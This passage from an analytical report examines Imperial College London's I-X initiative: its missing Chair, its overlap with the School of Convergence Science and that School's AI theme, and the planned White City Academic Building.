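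Tucci became Interim Vice-Dean for education at the Business School in July 2025, and FE News' *Professor Darren Meister appointed Vice-Dean (Education) of Imperial Business School* reported that he would stay until a successor arrived in 2026. During that time he was responsible for education at both the school and I-X. This could help I-X arrange courses with the school, but it must also have left him less time for plans such as the Mini-Masters and the Startupship, which had made little visible progress even before he took the interim role.

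The leaders may not spend much of their week at White City either. In August 2026, Imperial College London's *Professor Peter Pietzuch* listed his office in the Huxley Building at South Kensington. This does not show where he works most days, and he may also have a desk at I-X. But the founders thought it essential to put people in the same place, so it would be awkward if the leaders mostly worked elsewhere.

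A head of department who chairs I-X may also have a conflict of interest, because they represent both sides when the department and I-X disagree over a new post or a lecturer's teaching load. No such dispute is public. Having one person represent both sides might settle a dispute faster, but the other departments would have reason to examine the result closely.

The strongest evidence against the arrangement is what happened when Yeatman left. Imperial had a new department head ready, because a department cannot easily go without one. I-X apparently could go without a Chair, and a year and a half later none had been publicly identified. But I-X continued to award seed grants and take in new fellows, so the Co-Directors and support staff can evidently keep existing programmes going.

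A Chair probably matters more for things the Co-Directors cannot settle among themselves, such as asking the Provost for another large investment or persuading a dean to give up floor space. The Provost has also changed. By autumn 2025 Imperial had chosen Peter Haynes to succeed Walmsley, so any such request to the Provost would go to someone who had not sponsored I-X from the start.

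## I-X beside the School of Convergence Science and the planned Academic Building

While I-X was losing its Chair and its original sponsor, Imperial was committing to two larger projects that overlap with much of its work. The School of Convergence Science is a university-wide structure for interdisciplinary research, and AI belongs to one of its four themes. The Academic Building, a large new block at White City, would house computer scientists, mathematicians and business academics together. No public document seems to define how I-X relates to either project.

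### Four schools become one

Imperial announced the School in March 2024 as part of a new university strategy, Science for Humanity. At that point it planned four Schools, and in *Convergence science of unprecedented scale for unprecedented 21st century challenges* it promised to launch them all within two years. "Convergence science" is Imperial's name for research that combines disciplines so closely that new methods come out of it. The four Schools would cover human and artificial intelligence; health, medical technology and robotics; climate, energy and sustainability; and space, security and telecommunications.

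The Schools would give outside partners a way into the university, host large research programmes and offer PhD students something beyond their departments. According to EdCentral's *Imperial to create cross-cutting convergence science schools*, staff would join a School but stay affiliated to their departments, and Imperial hoped more cross-disciplinary master's courses would follow. Most of this resembles the founders' case for I-X.

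I-X appears on the same strategy page, as "our new digital foundry", but in a separate passage about Imperial's existing AI work. Imperial did not explain whether I-X would join the AI School, supply it with people or continue independently.

Three months later, Imperial's senior managers agreed that the Schools should succeed, and in some cases absorb, the Global Challenge Institutes as the main vehicles for interdisciplinary science, according to Imperial College London's *University Management Board Summary of Items for Discussion/Decision* (2024). They also wanted to address concerns about the effect on existing institutes. I-X is not in the summary, so managers may have thought it lay outside the reorganization, or they may not have considered it. The menu on the School's website (Imperial College London, *Impact*) now has an entry for the Global Challenge Institutes but none for I-X.

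In November 2024 Imperial named four Co-Directors for each School. The four would take turns as convener, or main point of contact, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial announces 'visionary leaders' for Schools of Convergence Science*. The Schools launched in June 2025. Evanson, in *Imperial launches Schools of Convergence Science to drive scientific discovery*, quoted Mary Ryan, the Vice-Provost for research and enterprise, who expected the Schools to be "constructive disruptors". The Schools would organize their work around missions such as very fast disaster relief and "empathetic artificial intelligence".

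By February 2026 Imperial had merged the four Schools into one and turned their subjects into themes.

### The School's reception in Council

Imperial's governing body, the Council, discussed the School on 27 February 2026. Imperial College London's *Minutes of Council Meeting* (2026) put it among the strategic projects that were progressing more slowly than others. Management told members that progress had picked up over the previous six months, after the merger gave the School a clearer focus on its missions and less emphasis on building infrastructure. The School now had an operations team, and a workshop with faculty leaders had helped define missions and milestones. Management also accepted that there was "still significant work to do".

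In the discussion that followed, members noted "significant challenges" in establishing the School at the pace first planned, and said that some aspects of the current structure might be acting as barriers, even after the merger. They suggested that the School could move faster with more leadership from academics and more use of the faculties' existing interdisciplinary work. They also wanted a clearer role for the School, so that it "complements, rather than competes with, existing activity". This was fairly urgent because UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, was about to offer new money for which the School might compete.

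I-X is an obvious example of existing activity, but the remark may not have been about I-X. Neither the February minutes nor those of the next meeting, in May, mention it, and the phrase could equally refer to the Global Challenge Institutes or to research centres in the faculties. The President, Hugh Brady, was slightly more specific when he spoke of sustained support for "cross-faculty initiatives", from seed funding up to the School, but he named no initiative other than the School. Deborah Ashby, who is on the I-X board, attended both meetings as a Council member. The minutes do not attribute comments in the discussion to individual members, so they do not show whether she spoke up for I-X.

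On 8 May, Brady told Council that Imperial was simplifying the School's governance and would announce a Director later. The post went to Anthony Bull, a biomedical engineer who had headed the Department of Bioengineering from 2012 to 2022 and had been the first convener for health and technology. According to Imperial College London's *Director of the School of Convergence Science*, he started on 1 June 2026 for a fixed three-year term. He manages the themes' Co-Directors, chairs the School's management committee and reports to the Vice-Provost for research and enterprise. He also helped to develop the Sir Michael Uren Hub, a biomedical engineering building at White City.

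### The Human and Artificial Intelligence theme

The first Co-Directors for human and artificial intelligence were Alessandra Russo (the convener), Payam Barnaghi, Will Branford and Aldo Faisal. All four still seem to be in post. Imperial College London's *Our leadership structure* lists Russo as convener under Bull, so the role had not rotated in this theme by mid-2026. The theme's own page still listed the other three as Co-Directors in October.

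They work in quite different fields. Russo works on logic, Faisal on neuroscience, and Barnaghi on AI for medicine. Branford is a physicist trying to build physical neural networks, hardware that could run AI on much less energy. They share the idea that researchers should study human and machine intelligence together, and that AI should extend what people can do instead of merely automating it.

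In its early 2026 magazine article, Imperial College London set out four ambitions for the theme:

- machines with emotional understanding, in the 2040s;
- AI that can act safely alongside people in complicated physical surroundings, in the 2030s;
- hardware as energy-efficient as biological intelligence, also in the 2030s;
- a "large everything model" that can reason, adapt and design new solutions, by 2035.

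These resemble the moonshots that the founders of I-X promised in 2021, although the dates are more distant. The last is also vague, since general-purpose AI models can already do all three things to some degree. The second would need somewhere to test robots among people, and Imperial wrote that this work would happen in "our human-robotic living labs". I-X planned laboratories of this kind for its floors at White City, but it is unclear from the article whether they are the same ones.

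In December 2025 Imperial agreed a five-year partnership with Thomson Reuters, the information company, to create a joint laboratory for research on training AI models, their safety and their effects on society. Peter Pietzuch had expected I-X to make this kind of arrangement easier, but Imperial presents the laboratory as an achievement of the School's theme. Russo, who is also an I-X academic, represented Imperial in the photograph with the company's staff. I-X may have had some part in the agreement, but Imperial does not publicly credit it.

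### How the School and I-X compare

The two bodies have similar aims but different resources.

| | I-X | School of Convergence Science |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research, teaching and entrepreneurship in AI, data science and digital technology | Research missions under four themes, one of them human and artificial intelligence |
| Membership | Academics in joint posts, fellows, affiliates and people on particular projects | Staff who remain in their departments; Imperial does not seem to publish a list beyond leaders and support staff |
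| Leadership | Three Co-Directors and a board, with no publicly named Chair | A Director, and a team of Co-Directors for each theme |
| Reporting line | Unpublished, but probably to the Provost | To the Vice-Provost for research and enterprise |
| Location | Two floors of the I-HUB at White City | No building of its own that Imperial has announced |

I-X has more of what researchers use day to day: floor space, a master's degree, fellowships and a share in permanent posts. The School has a stronger position in the university. It is part of the current strategy, managers report to Council on its progress, and its Director has a published job description. The School also now has a single head, which I-X apparently no longer has.

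The theme is also better staffed, at least in communications. Imperial College London's *Human and Artificial Intelligence* lists a relationship manager, a communications and events officer, an administrator and a school manager shared with the health theme. I-X's staff page listed no communications manager as of July 2026. A company looking to work with Imperial's AI researchers might well find the School first.

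Many of the same people work in both I-X and the School of Convergence Science. The I-X staff page includes the School titles of Faisal, who is on the board, and Barnaghi, who takes part in an I-X research initiative. Russo is one of the core academics. Branford is not on the page.

Three of the four Co-Directors of the space, security and telecoms theme (Jonathan Eastwood, Kin Leung and Julie McCann) are also on the I-X page. Six of the 16 people who led the four Schools at their launch have a listed connection with I-X, and none of the six comes from the health or sustainability themes.

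This makes open rivalry less likely, because the bodies often share the people who would have to compete. But it doesn't settle which body should apply for a grant, host a partner or take credit for a result. Someone like Russo, with a place in Computing, I-X and the School, presumably has to decide case by case. The arrangement may work well enough while there is plenty of money, but it could be harder to defend if managers start looking for duplication.

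### The Academic Building

Imperial bought the southern part of its White City site in 2013 and got outline planning permission for it in 2019. In June 2024 its managers approved the business case for an academic building there, with room for up to 7,500 students and 700 staff. Imperial College London's *Introducing our plans for a new academic building at White City Campus* (2025), a set of consultation panels, shows a 12-storey building with laboratories, offices, lecture theatres and two lower floors open to the public.

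According to the student newspaper Felix's *New White City building to host entire Computing department* (2026), all of Computing's teaching and research should move to the new building, along with parts of Mathematics, Chemistry and the Business School. The article says the building will have 14 floors and should be Imperial's largest. Imperial's public description is less specific about departments, but the membership of the committee overseeing the project is consistent with Felix's list. Imperial College London's *Committee remit and terms of reference* lists the heads of Computing and Mathematics, a vice-dean of the Business School and a professor of chemistry. It also lists the head of Earth Science and Engineering and the director of the School of Public Health, whose departments Felix did not name.

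Council's most recent published decision on the building was on 8 May 2026. Imperial College London's *Minutes of Council Meeting* (2026) record approval for detailed technical design and for a pre-construction agreement, estimated to cost £14.4 million, which pays a contractor to plan the work before the main building contract. Imperial had already spent just under £18 million and expected the total to reach about £32 million by December, when Council would consider the next approval. The May decision was the second of four planned checkpoints, so it did not commit Imperial to finishing the building.

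The timetable has slipped. According to Imperial College London's *Minutes of Council Meeting* (2025), managers had planned to ask Council for the contractual commitment in September 2026 but later moved this to December to allow more time to find subcontractors and firm up the cost. The local council, Hammersmith & Fulham, gave planning approval in September 2026. Preparatory work has begun, and Imperial now expects the main contractor, Multiplex, to start on site in the first quarter of 2027.

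The consultation panels listed a construction start in mid-2026 and completion in late 2029. If construction takes as long as originally planned, the building will not be ready until 2030. Imperial does not appear to have published a new completion date.

Imperial intends to pay for its building programme mainly from academic income and donations. The financial model assumes more students and higher overseas fees, and the Academic Building would increase teaching capacity by about 17 per cent. Donations are the least certain part. In November 2025, Council members heard that they could range from £50 million to £300–400 million over five years. The case for affording the building depends heavily on teaching, although Imperial describes it as an "engine" for AI research. Space for researchers from different departments to mix will therefore have to compete with lecture rooms and the needs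 of several thousand students.

### What the move could mean for I-X

The building would remove the main practical obstacle to the "mixed campus", at least for Computing. A computer scientist in I-X may now have a department and students at South Kensington and colleagues from other fields at White City. If the whole department moves, working with I-X will no longer mean leaving the department for the day. Under the current plan, all the core I-X academics in Computing would move. Whether at least nine others, in Mathematics and the Business School, also move depends on which parts of their departments Imperial chooses to move.

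The same move could make I-X less necessary. Its two floors are valuable partly because the departments are elsewhere, and they will matter less beside a building that Imperial is designing to mix the same disciplines on a far larger scale. Imperial plans to "convene and co-locate academics, industry and other stakeholders" there, which is very close to what the founders wanted from I-X.

Sharing a building does not by itself produce joint courses, partnerships or appointments. Computing and Mathematics could easily occupy separate floors and continue to work separately. I-X already has experience of working across departments and could help the new neighbours collaborate.

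I-X may also be needed to link the departments that move with those that stay. Felix does not list Electrical and Electronic Engineering, which owns the I-X master's degree, among the departments that will move. If it stays at South Kensington, it will be further from Computing than it is now. The same would be true of Physics and the Dyson School of Design Engineering, which each have a core academic in I-X.

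No public source places I-X in the Academic Building. Imperial does not mention I-X in the consultation panels or on the project's web page, and neither I-X nor the School of Convergence Science has its own seat on the project committee. I-X may be indirectly represented there through Ashby, since the Dean of the Faculty of Medicine is a member. She could raise I-X's need for space, but she would be representing Medicine.
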